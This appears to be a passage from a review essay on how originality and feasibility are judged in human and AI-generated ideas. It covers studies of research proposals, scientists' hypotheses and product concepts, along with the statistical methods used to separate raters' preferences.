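Perplexity, a related measure, is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is e raised to the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability that the model gave to each successive word or word fragment. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. In Tutone and colleagues' stories, perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with almost every scale, most strongly with effectiveness (−0.23), so readers slightly preferred the predictable stories. For single metaphorical words, however, *Surprisal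 and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports moderate positive correlations between a word's unpredictability and people's novelty ratings, which vary with genre. A likely reason for the difference is that a fresh metaphor's unpredictability is concentrated in one word, while a story's average also includes odd names and clumsy sentences.

Neither measure is much use for judging a research idea, since a scientist can describe a revolutionary experiment in ordinary prose. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes measures of words, word sequences and sentence structure from model judges, which are meant to assess the ideas themselves. However, *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even frontier models fail to judge novelty reliably. Perplexity is better suited to testing for typicality bias, because it measures how familiar the wording is.

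### Comparison with the literature

A research idea's originality usually depends on whether someone has already published it. One automated method in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* retrieves related papers, ranks them by how closely their purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application match the idea's, and judges the idea against the closest ten. It agreed with expert labels on 81% of test ideas, which is encouraging, but the test included only 32 ideas.

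Experts who rate an idea's novelty compare it with earlier work from memory, and they can miss a great deal. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-generated research proposals as more novel than human ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to presume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals made with a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from a system called The AI Scientist.

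The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for one that matched the method of one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to check these cases. The authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes the claims that nobody could confirm because the authors were unreachable.

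Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One was a proposal to estimate a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was the weighted adjacency matrix from a 2023 paper, renamed. The rest of the method also matched that paper step by step. Si and colleagues' reviewers missed the match and mistook apparent novelty for real novelty, an error that a preference for feasible ideas would not explain.

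People looking for copying may find too much of it. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more, although the 24% already reflects these corrections. A bigger limitation is that the experts didn't search human-written proposals in the same way, and researchers also reinvent each other's methods. The study therefore shows that ordinary novelty ratings can miss reinvented methods, but not that language models reinvent them more often than researchers do.

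Software also failed to detect copied ideas reliably. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a proposal together with its source, each recognized the copying in about 89% of cases. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, GPT-4o detected 69% and Claude 51%. The commercial service Turnitin and the literature search system OpenScholar detected none of the 36 proposals tested on them. Newer models may search better than these 2024 ones, but a search that finds nothing is still only weak evidence that an idea is new.

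### Feasibility

Most researchers measure feasibility by asking people to rate it, and the ratings depend on what resources the raters assume are available. A proposal that needs a thousand graphics processors is feasible for a large company but not for a small university group. Raters can answer consistently only if the researchers specify a budget, a deadline and a team.

Scores with other names can also include feasibility. The raters in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) scored "usefulness", which their instructions defined as practicality. If they had favoured ideas with high usefulness scores, it would have been unclear whether they preferred ideas that were easy to carry out or ideas that would do some good. The originality judges in *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance* had to set aside uses that were impossible in principle. This is reasonable for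 a creativity test, but it removes some of the ideas on which originality and feasibility conflict most.

The benchmark AI Idea Bench tries to assess ideas without human raters. It breaks an idea into steps, links each step to published papers and estimates feasibility from those papers' citation counts, adjusted for age. As *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* points out, this measures the papers' influence. A widely cited method may not work for the step in question, or may be incompatible with the step before it. The benchmark's developers didn't report checking the scores against human judgements of whether each step would work. Citation counts may also be lower for ideas that rely on little-known methods, in which case the measure alone would make originality and feasibility appear to conflict.

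Trying an idea out is a more direct test of feasibility, but it requires a definition of success. In ScienceAgentBench, another benchmark in the same survey, a model wrote programs for 102 data-analysis tasks. With three attempts at each task, its programs ran without errors in 92.2% of cases but solved the task in only 32.4%. A test that only checks whether the code runs would therefore rate many more ideas as feasible than one that checks whether the code solves the task.

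### Chosen ideas against the pool

Once ideas have been scored for originality and feasibility, researchers can test whether people's choices are biased. There is no standard test, and *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* found many different tasks and little agreement on how to measure performance. The simplest test is Rietzschel's, which compares the originality of the chosen ideas with the average originality of the pool.

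An example shows how much this test can hide when original ideas are also harder to carry out. Suppose that three people, Ann, Ben and Cleo, each rate the same six ideas and pick their top three:

| Idea | Originality | Feasibility | Ann's overall score | Ben's overall score | Cleo's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7.6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
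| D | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| E | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| F | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Originality and feasibility both average 5, and their correlation is −0.5. All three people choose A, B and D, which average 3.7 for originality and 7 for feasibility. All three people seem equally averse to originality by the pool-average test.

Ann, Ben and Cleo want different things. Ann scores ideas on feasibility alone. Ben starts from feasibility, then subtracts half a point for each point of originality above 5 and adds half a point for each point below. Cleo likes originality, so she adds 0.2 points where Ben subtracts 0.5. She still picks the same three ideas because feasibility counts for much more in her score.

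### Separating the two qualities

A regression can tell these three people apart. It looks for the weights that best reproduce a rater's overall scores from the scores on each quality:

overall score = rater's baseline + b₁ × originality + b₂ × feasibility + b₃ × usefulness + error

Each rater has their own baseline, so a generous rater doesn't look like someone who happened to receive better ideas. Saakyan and colleagues included such a baseline for each writer, and another for each passage. If raters compare pairs instead of giving scores, the corresponding formula is

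ln(odds that A beats B) = b₁ × (A's lead in originality) + b₂ × (A's lead in feasibility) + b₃ × (A's lead in usefulness)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score gap divided into parts. The baseline drops out because the same rater judges both ideas.

When originality is the only predictor of scores for the six ideas, Ann's scores fall by 0.5 for each extra point of originality, Ben's by 1 and Cleo's by 0.3. Ann's scores fall only because the more original ideas in this pool are less feasible, by half a point for each extra point of originality.

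Including feasibility removes this effect. First take each score's distance from its average and add up the products over the six ideas. This gives 28 for originality with itself, 28 for feasibility with itself and −14 for originality with feasibility. Ann's overall scores give −14 with originality and 28 with feasibility. Her weight on originality is then

b₁ = (28 × (−14) − (−14) × 28) / (28 × 28 − (−14)²) = 0 / 588 = 0

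and her weight on feasibility is 1. The same calculation gives Ben a weight of −0.5 on originality and Cleo 0.2, so the regression recovers exactly what each of them wanted.

### What the weights can't show

Noise in the feasibility scores can make raters seem averse to originality when they aren't. Suppose a large pool of ideas had the same averages and correlation as the six ideas, but only 70% of the variation in its feasibility scores was real. Ann's weight on feasibility would come out at about 0.64 instead of 1, and her weight on originality at −0.18 instead of 0. The regression can't fully adjust for feasibility using a noisy measure of it, so part of feasibility's effect shows up in the weight on originality. A small negative weight on originality is therefore poor evidence of dislike unless the feasibility scores are very reliable.

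A strong correlation between originality and feasibility also makes it harder to estimate how much weight raters give to each. Compared with uncorrelated qualities, a correlation of −0.5 increases the uncertainty in these weights by about 15%, and a correlation of −0.9 more than doubles it. If the pool has no ideas that are both original and feasible, or neither, researchers have almost no way to distinguish a preference for originality from a preference for feasibility. They can add such ideas deliberately.

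The regression also adjusts only for measured variables. If original hypotheses are less likely to be true and nobody asked raters about truth, a rater who sensibly doubts those hypotheses will seem to dislike originality. A separate truth scale like that of Bao and colleagues would avoid this. Averaging over raters can also hide differences between them. If half a panel has Ben's weight of −0.5 and the other half has +0.5, the panel will look indifferent to originality.

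The wording of the overall question matters too. According to *Are children really more creative than adults?*, raters' overall creativity scores depended more on how novel they thought a response was than on how effective they thought it was. These raters were judging creativity, and might have weighed novelty and effectiveness differently if they had been choosing what to build.

Even precise weights don't establish a bias without a benchmark. Cleo's weight of 0.2 on originality may be exactly right.

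### Changing originality and nothing else

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by varying originality directly. Researchers write pairs of ideas that serve the same purpose at the same cost and differ mainly in how familiar the approach is. For example, patients recovering from a hip operation might listen to music in one version and to recordings of their own footsteps in the other. Both versions need a phone and the same staff. A separate group first confirms that the two versions seem equally useful and feasible but differ in originality. New raters then each see one version at random, and a difference in overall scores between the versions is evidence of a preference for or against originality.

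Familiarity is itself evidence that an idea will work. People know that music helps some patients relax, so they may expect the music trial to succeed even if they read that both trials have the same chance. Researchers could ask raters afterwards how likely each trial was to work and discard pairs where the answers differ. The remaining pairs would be ones in which the original version is unusually convincing, so the result might not apply to original ideas in general.

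The experiments by Mueller and by van Broekhoven changed the rater's situation and kept the ideas the same. Such experiments can show what makes people care more or less about originality, but they don't directly measure how much people care about it.

### Length, polish and first impressions

AI-generated ideas tend to be longer and more detailed than human ones, which can raise their scores for reasons unrelated to the idea. Domanti and colleagues compared 3,548 uses for a shoe and a fork from ChatGPT-4o with 1,265 from 81 students. When ChatGPT-4o rated the uses for originality, it gave its own 3.49 out of 5 and those of the more creative half of the students 3.07. After they cut every response down to its core idea, the scores fell to 2.06 and 2.78, putting these students ahead. The order also reversed with two specialized scoring programs, though only narrowly for one.

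Cutting a response to its core idea may remove some of the idea as well as the padding. Domanti and colleagues give an example from earlier work, a response that began "Portable Zen Garden" and then explained that one fills a shoe with sand and adds pebbles and a toothpick rake. The core idea was "Portable Zen Garden", which doesn't mention what the shoe was for.

It's unclear whether length misleads people in the same way. The two trained students already preferred the creative students' uses with the detail included (2.11 against 1.99), but they didn't rate the shortened versions. Tutone and colleagues' readers gave the AI stories significantly higher scores for elaboration (3.54 against 3.17) and authenticity, but not for originality. This suggests that readers can notice extra detail without mistaking it for originality, at least in stories.

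Researchers can rewrite all ideas in one style and to a similar length, or include length in the regression. They should also hide who wrote each idea, since raters may have opinions about AI. This may not be enough, because a simple program in Gupta and Pruthi's study used the words in a proposal's title to tell whether a person or a language model wrote it, and was right 94% of the time. Experts may pick up on the same words, so researchers should ask them at the end to guess the source of each idea and check whether the guesses predict the ratings.

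A single good impression can also influence every score a rater gives, which psychologists call the halo effect. In Tutone and colleagues' data, readers' creativity scores correlated with their scores on all ten other scales, from novelty to fluency. Some of this correlation may reflect real quality, because good writers often do several things well. But if a rater scores a proposal they like higher on everything, its originality and overall scores will rise together, and the regression will show a preference for originality that the rater may not have.

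One remedy is to have people other than the choosers score originality and feasibility, so that the choosers' enthusiasm can't affect those scores. But a low weight on originality could then simply mean that the choosers hadn't noticed it. Asking them to score originality too, preferably on another day, would help show whether they had.

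## What experts reward in AI-generated research ideas

Rietzschel's students favoured practical ideas for their department and passed over original ones. Two large studies suggest that researchers don't judge AI-generated ideas this way, though the results seem to contradict each other. In language technology, reviewers gave high overall scores to proposals they found novel and paid almost no attention to feasibility. In biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, researchers were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true, and novelty mattered much less.

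### Human and AI proposals side by side

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared natural language processing research proposals written by people with proposals written by a language model. Every proposal was for a new way to prompt a language model, for example to reduce its factual errors or improve its code. Such projects need little computing equipment, which mattered because the researchers wanted other people to carry them out later.

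Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal for $300, and the writers of the five highest-scoring proposals received another $1,000. For each human proposal, the AI system supplied one on the same topic. The system, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200, and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si chose a second set of 49 AI ideas by hand, 17 of which the system had also picked.

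Seventy-nine researchers, nearly all experienced reviewers, wrote 298 reviews. They earned $25 per review and spent about half an hour on each. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each proposal. All proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. Si then checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts guessed the source correctly only half the time.

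The rewriting couldn't remove every difference between the AI and human proposals. AI proposals averaged about 1,190 words and human ones about 900. Some AI ideas also had grand names, which could make an idea look newer than it is. Two were called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" and "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting", while one human proposal was called "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge".

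| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the system | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues tested the differences in three ways, treating each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Novelty was the only quality on which both sets of AI ideas beat the human ones in all three tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

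The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers described some human ideas as sound but unexciting. One wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work." The writers may have preferred feasible ideas when choosing what to submit, as students often did in the brainstorming experiments, but this is only a guess because nobody recorded which ideas they rejected.

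The last column of the table reports a small experiment in idea selection. Si's choices scored higher than the system's on every scale, including novelty and feasibility. But Si was only one expert, he had helped design the study, and the reviewers didn't score the rest of the pool.

### What made up the overall score

The overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty, 0.64 with expected effectiveness and only 0.10 with feasibility. The correlation with excitement is little help in identifying what reviewers valued, because a reviewer who finds a proposal exciting has largely decided that it is good.

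The other correlations are more informative, but they are not independent, because reviewers also expected the more novel proposals to be more effective (a correlation of 0.36). In a joint regression calculated from the published correlations, the standardized weights are 0.57 for novelty, 0.43 for expected effectiveness and 0.03 for feasibility. So if two proposals seemed equally novel and equally likely to work, the more feasible one had almost no advantage.

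Feasibility scores varied about as much as reviewers' other scores, with standard deviations between 1.6 and 2.0. But the choice of topic had already excluded most projects that a small team couldn't attempt, so a low feasibility score usually meant that a project would be slow or expensive. One proposal required further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, and a reviewer warned that this would take "quite a lot of GPUs". Reviewers therefore gave feasibility little weight within a pool of mostly practical projects. They might give it much more if half the proposals were beyond a small team's means.

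A halo effect could also have raised the weight on novelty, because each reviewer gave a proposal all of its scores, not just one. Reviewers did not agree much about which proposals were good. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether one half's scores separated the other half's top quarter of ideas from its bottom quarter. The halves agreed in 56% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66% and 72% among reviewers of finished papers at two machine-learning conferences. The correlations are therefore stronger evidence of what impresses an individual reviewer than of which proposals are better.

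Even so, there is little evidence in these data that experts preferred feasible proposals. A halo effect should have raised the feasibility scores of well-liked proposals too, but it evidently didn't raise them much.

### Which hypotheses scientists would pursue

Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had derived from the scientists' own preprints. They invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each scientist received five hypotheses, chosen from the output of 26 models to differ as much as possible from one another. The scientists had to pass a short test on the definitions used in the ratings before they could begin. One question was whether it would be easier to test the effect of listening practice on English writing scores or the persistence of social conflict in a society with a single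 collective consciousness.

The authors scored all five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, then stated how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper. The analysis compared each score with the same scientist's average, so that generous and strict raters didn't distort the result. Each extra point for probability of being true was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to study a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

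The surgeon in the earlier example gave the recorded-footsteps hypothesis 8 for originality, 8 for feasibility and 2 for probability. If the surgeon gave a more conventional hypothesis 4, 8 and 6, the footsteps hypothesis would gain 4 × 0.12 points for being more original and lose 4 × 0.31 for being less probable, leaving it about 0.8 points behind. It takes more than two and a half points of originality to make up for one point of probability.

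Novelty made scientists more willing to adopt a hypothesis, by about as much as feasibility did. The two weights differ by 0.007, about the standard error of each. If scientists had the preference for feasibility that this comparison is meant to detect, feasibility would have had a clearly larger weight than novelty. Bao and colleagues summarize the results by saying that scientists discount novelty, but this is true only in comparison with probability.

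The ordering is fairly secure. It stayed the same in two other statistical models and after a correction for differences between the scientists who responded and those who didn't. The correction used field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier use of AI in research. It couldn't adjust for opinions about AI, which may matter because only 6% of those invited took part. Some recipients disliked AI so strongly that they sent inappropriate replies, while others wrote to praise the project.

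A bigger difficulty is that the survey defined feasibility as testability. A hypothesis scored 9 if it stated clear relations between measurable variables and the author could readily imagine an experiment. A hypothesis that needed a thirty-year study of a million people could meet that standard. The weight of 0.13 therefore doesn't measure how much scientists care about cost, time or equipment, which are most of what feasibility means in a laboratory.

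The instructions also said that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". Many true hypotheses are unintuitive, and people tend to find familiar ideas more intuitive. Some of the weight on probability may therefore reflect a preference for familiar ideas.

Nobody tested the hypotheses, so we don't know whether the scientists gave probability too much weight. A scientist with time for only one more project has good reason to ask whether it will work out. People can still learn something from a false hypothesis, but journal editors are less interested in it.

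### Ideas like one's own

Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled the ones in their own papers. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between the two texts' vectors, which equals one minus their semantic distance. Among hypotheses with equal scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, a one-unit increase in similarity was associated with a 1.28-point increase in willingness to adopt.

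They call similarity the strongest single driver of adoption, but this is misleading because it compares a full unit of similarity with one point on a nine-point scale. A full unit is the entire difference between unrelated texts and texts with identical vectors, while one point is a small step. A difference of 0.1 in similarity went with only 0.13 points of willingness, less than half as much as one extra point of probability.

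Similarity also affected the scores themselves. A hypothesis that was 0.1 closer to the author's own scored about 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. Together with the direct effect, and using the weights above, these changes raise willingness by about 0.23 points. The lower novelty score reduces willingness by only 0.04 points, much less than similarity adds in other ways.

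The high probability scores may reflect knowledge that other raters lack, rather than bias. A scientist who has just finished a paper on a hypothesis knows the evidence for it, and may already have the data and equipment for a closely related study. On the other hand, the question was about a new paper, and authors had the least left to investigate on the hypotheses closest to their own.

Cosine similarity depends on wording as well as content, so a hypothesis can resemble an author's own because it makes the same claim or because it uses the same vocabulary. Typicality bias might therefore contribute. Bao and colleagues didn't separate the two, which would require rewriting the same hypothesis in familiar and unfamiliar language.

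### Differences by field and seniority

Scientists' willingness to adopt the AI hypotheses was highest in medicine and lowest in social science, a gap of 0.23 points with rated quality held constant. Most of the gap came from highly cited social scientists. The most-cited social scientists were 0.51 points less willing than the least-cited, compared with differences of only 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. Among the least-cited scientists, willingness didn't differ significantly between fields.

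Highly cited scientists were less interested in the hypotheses than their junior colleagues, though they did not rate them as significantly less novel, feasible or probable. They may have had more ideas of their own, less time, or a stronger dislike of taking suggestions from a machine. The last explanation is possible because the survey told the scientists that models had generated the hypotheses. However, how much a scientist had used AI in earlier research didn't predict willingness, which counts slightly against it.

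Social scientists also gave their hypotheses lower scores for novelty, feasibility and probability than other scientists gave theirs. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in fields where researchers disagree about interpretation and findings depend on context. Social scientists may also just be harsher raters. The scores can't rule this out, because social scientists rated hypotheses from their own field and nobody else rated the same ones.

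Experts in biology and medicine gave probability more weight than social scientists did, about 0.33 compared with 0.27. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the high cost of failed experiments in the life sciences. The weight on novelty didn't differ significantly between fields, and even social scientists gave probability about twice as much weight as novelty.

### What happened when people carried out the proposals

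Scores for proposals are predictions. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how accurate those predictions were by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out language-technology proposals from the earlier comparison. Each researcher chose preferred topics and was randomly assigned a proposal from them, without learning its source. The AI system wrote 24 of the proposals and people wrote 19.

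The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote up their experiments in short papers. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The proposals to be carried out were chosen at random, so the study largely avoids the usual problem of never learning how unpopular ideas would have fared.

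| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers had to guess how effective a method would be before it was tested, and could look at the results afterwards. Their guesses were accurate on average for human ideas but almost two points too high for AI ideas. Scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four scales.

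The study is much stronger evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas than that those ideas ended up worse than the human ones. With each of the 181 reviews treated as a separate data point, the human projects scored significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But four or five reviewers judged each paper, and if its experiment failed they all saw the same failure, so their scores weren't independent. With one average per project, none of the differences between the groups' final scores was significant. For effectiveness, the human projects averaged 4.78 and the AI projects 4.13, but the difference had a p-value of 0.27 after a correction for testing several scales, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

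Judged by later outcomes, these reviewers were too optimistic about promising proposals rather than too cautious. They had found the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, but the AI ideas lost ground once the results came in. If the reviewers had undervalued unfamiliar ideas because nobody had shown that these would work, the AI ideas should have gained ground.

### Reasons for the fall

Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean. The AI proposals that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all AI proposals in the full comparison averaged about 5.5. The human proposals that people carried out had scored 4.83, compared with a human average of 5.1. Unusually high and low scores are partly luck, so new reviewers would have tended to score both groups closer to their averages even without any experiments. If both groups had returned fully to their averages,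 the AI scores would have fallen by about half a point and the human scores would have risen by about a quarter of a point. Together, these shifts would explain less than half of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' changes.

The reviewers' comments suggest what caused the rest. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing social bias: "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." The comment is reasonable for a plan, but a score based on that assumption will be too high whenever the method may fail. Reviewers of the finished projects saw whether the method had worked, and they noticed weak baselines, high computing costs and unsuitable measurements that few proposal reviewers had mentioned.

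In at least one case, reviewers rewarded a proposal for including a study that was too expensive to run. An AI proposal called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and this was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried out the project used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations in this way from six of the 24 AI projects and from none of the human projects. The low weight reviewers gave to feasibility did some harm here, but not enough to explain the overall result, since the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues excluded those six projects.

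The people who carried out AI ideas also worked fewer hours on average than those who carried out human ideas, 94 compared with 113. This might have hurt their results, though reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the proposal.

Novelty scores also fell by about one point for AI ideas but didn't fall for human ones, even though running an experiment doesn't make an idea less novel. Some reviewers who read only the proposal had probably mistaken apparent novelty for real novelty. That would fit Gupta and Pruthi's finding that some of the AI system's ideas closely matched published methods. The later reviewers spent longer on each project, about 52 minutes compared with 32, and may have recognized more of the earlier work. But a disappointing result could also have lowered their opinion of everything else.

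Polished text can also look better than a tested idea in other settings. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) report a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas, each with one version that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten of the 26 pairs. This is weak evidence that the judge overvalued the rewrites, because even a judge who usually recognized the better version would sometimes be wrong, and some rewrites could have been better.

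The execution study compared AI ideas with human ideas, so it didn't isolate the effect of novelty. Reviewers had also rated the AI ideas as more exciting and more likely to work, and any of these ratings may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to novelty. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals that had excited reviewers most tended to become less exciting papers. Reviewers couldn't predict success well, and nothing suggests that they would have done better by favouring novelty more.

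### Is there a trade-off between novelty and feasibility?

In the reviews that Si and colleagues collected, novelty and feasibility scores were almost unrelated. More novel proposals tended to score slightly lower for feasibility, but the correlation was −0.07, so differences in one score account for about 0.5% of the differences in the other. With 298 reviews, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The reviews therefore give little support to the common assumption that original research is harder to carry out.

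Experts rated the AI system's ideas about 0.8 points higher than the human writers' ideas on novelty and about 0.3 points lower on feasibility. In practice, the AI ideas weren't much harder to carry out. They needed 3.1 changes per project, compared with 2.9 for human ideas, and took less time, partly because people dropped the planned human evaluations.

The trade-off between originality and feasibility looks stronger across AI systems, but the evidence is limited. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* tested five systems running on the language model GPT-5.4 and found a correlation of −0.94 between their average originality and feasibility scores. The system from the Si study scored 7.2 for originality and 4.4 for feasibility, while The AI Scientist scored 4.7 and 7.9. When the same five systems ran on GLM-5.2, the correlation was only −0.25. Language models assigned these scores, and their originality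 ratings agreed only modestly with the experts' ratings in the Si study (0.36 to 0.38). Five systems are also too few to establish a general relation.

The survey by Bao and colleagues suggests another reason why novelty and feasibility might seem to conflict. Authors rated hypotheses that resembled their own lower for novelty and higher for feasibility. An author who has run a similar study can easily imagine the experiment, but a less familiar hypothesis might be just as easy for another scientist to test. Novel ideas may therefore seem less feasible partly because raters have less experience with similar work.

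### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. The table shows how much each quality mattered to experts when the others were held constant. The columns use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Quality | Weight in the overall score, Si and colleagues | Weight in willingness to adopt, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.57 | 0.12 |
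| Feasibility | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Expected effectiveness, or probability of being true | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Both groups cared a lot about whether an idea would turn out well, and neither clearly ranked feasibility above novelty. They disagreed mainly about how much novelty matters.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference in results. Si and colleagues modelled their form on conference reviewing, where novelty is one of the main reasons to accept a paper, while Bao and colleagues asked scientists what they would study next. A reviewer can admire a proposal without wanting to spend a year on it. The students in Rietzschel's study also made quite different choices from the same list of ideas when asked to pick the "most creative" instead of the "best".

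Ownership of the work may have had a similar effect. The reviewers would never have to carry out the proposals, whereas the scientists were imagining their own next paper. The Dutch children who expected to build their toy elephant paid much less attention to originality than those who didn't. But they also moved strongly towards feasible ideas, while the scientists didn't give feasibility more weight than novelty. This could be because the survey's feasibility scale left out cost and effort, or because the scientists weren't committing themselves to anything. The execution study can't settle the question of ownership, because the people who carried out the proposals hadn't chosen the ideas, though they could keep the projects and several developed theirs into papers.

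Money seems a less likely explanation. Neither group had a financial reason to be cautious, because the language-technology reviewers received a fixed fee whether or not their predictions came true, and the scientists were volunteers who risked nothing by being wrong. Reviewers who stood to lose money on failed projects might have given feasibility more weight and been slower to assume that a method would work.

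A failed project wastes more time and money in some fields than in others. A prompting experiment may take a few weeks and some computing fees, while an animal study can use up a large part of a grant. The heavier weight on probability in biology and medicine fits this explanation, but the range between fields, from 0.27 to 0.33, is small. For field to explain the whole disagreement, language-technology researchers would have to differ from social scientists far more than social scientists differ from biologists. Bao and colleagues can't rule this out because they left out arXiv, the preprint server where most computing research appears.

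Some of the difference may also come from the statistical methods. Si and colleagues' correlations mix differences between ideas with differences between reviewers, while the main weights in Bao and colleagues' survey compare ideas rated by the same person. When Bao and colleagues compared scientists' average scores instead, those who found the hypotheses more novel in general were more willing to adopt them, and novelty had about three times the weight of feasibility (0.22 against 0.07). This is closer to the pattern among the language-technology reviewers, though probability still had the largest weight.

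An experiment could give the same proposals to researchers in one field, randomly assigning half of them to review the proposals and half to choose one for their own next project. If novelty mattered much less to those choosing a project, differences between fields could not be the reason. Asking some of the choosers to carry out the project would show whether people choose more cautiously when they will actually spend a year on it.

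## What customers, readers and writers reward in AI-generated ideas and stories

Researchers who reviewed AI-generated proposals gave novelty a lot of weight, while those choosing their own next project gave it much less. Customers differ from both groups because they only decide whether they want a product and don't have to build it.

### Products that students would buy

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from people and from GPT-4. The human ideas came from 50 MBA students in a 2021 product design course, before ChatGPT existed. The students had to think of a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 produce 200 more. GPT-4 received the same instructions as the students, and for half of its ideas it was also given six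 successful ideas from earlier classes.

College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". A separate panel rated how novel each idea seemed compared with other products they had seen, so nobody's enthusiasm for a product could raise its novelty score. Each panel gave about twenty ratings per idea.

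| | Student ideas | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Purchase intent (0–100) | 40.4 | 46.4 | 49.3 |
| Novelty (0–100) | 40.6 | 36.7 | 36.1 |
| Ideas among the 40 most wanted | 5 | 15 | 20 |

These buyers seem to have been close to indifferent to novelty. Across all 400 ideas, novelty and purchase intent had a correlation of only −0.08, which could be due to chance. Noisy ratings can hide a relation, but even if only half the variation in each score were real, the corrected correlation would be about −0.16. Part of the correlation also arises because GPT-4's ideas scored higher than those from the other source on one scale and lower on the other.

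Choosing the ideas customers most want can lower average novelty even if customers are indifferent to novelty. The full set of ideas averaged 38.5 for novelty. The 40 most wanted ideas would average 36.9 if each were as novel as is typical for its source, because 35 of them came from GPT-4, whose ideas were typically less novel.

The buyers' preference for GPT-4's ideas had little to do with wording. GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, and a new panel rated the originals and the rewrites, with no rater seeing both versions of an idea. Purchase intent was less than one point higher for the rewrites, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 2.3 points. GPT-4's own ideas had led the students' by 6 to 9 points. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that MBA students are trained to pitch, so rewriting might help other people's ideas more.

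Buyers may also be right to ignore novelty in a cheap product. Terwiesch and colleagues cite Laura Kornish and Karl Ulrich, who found that average purchase intent in the target market was the best indicator of an idea's later value. But nobody brought these 400 products to market, and people can say they would buy something without having to pay for it.

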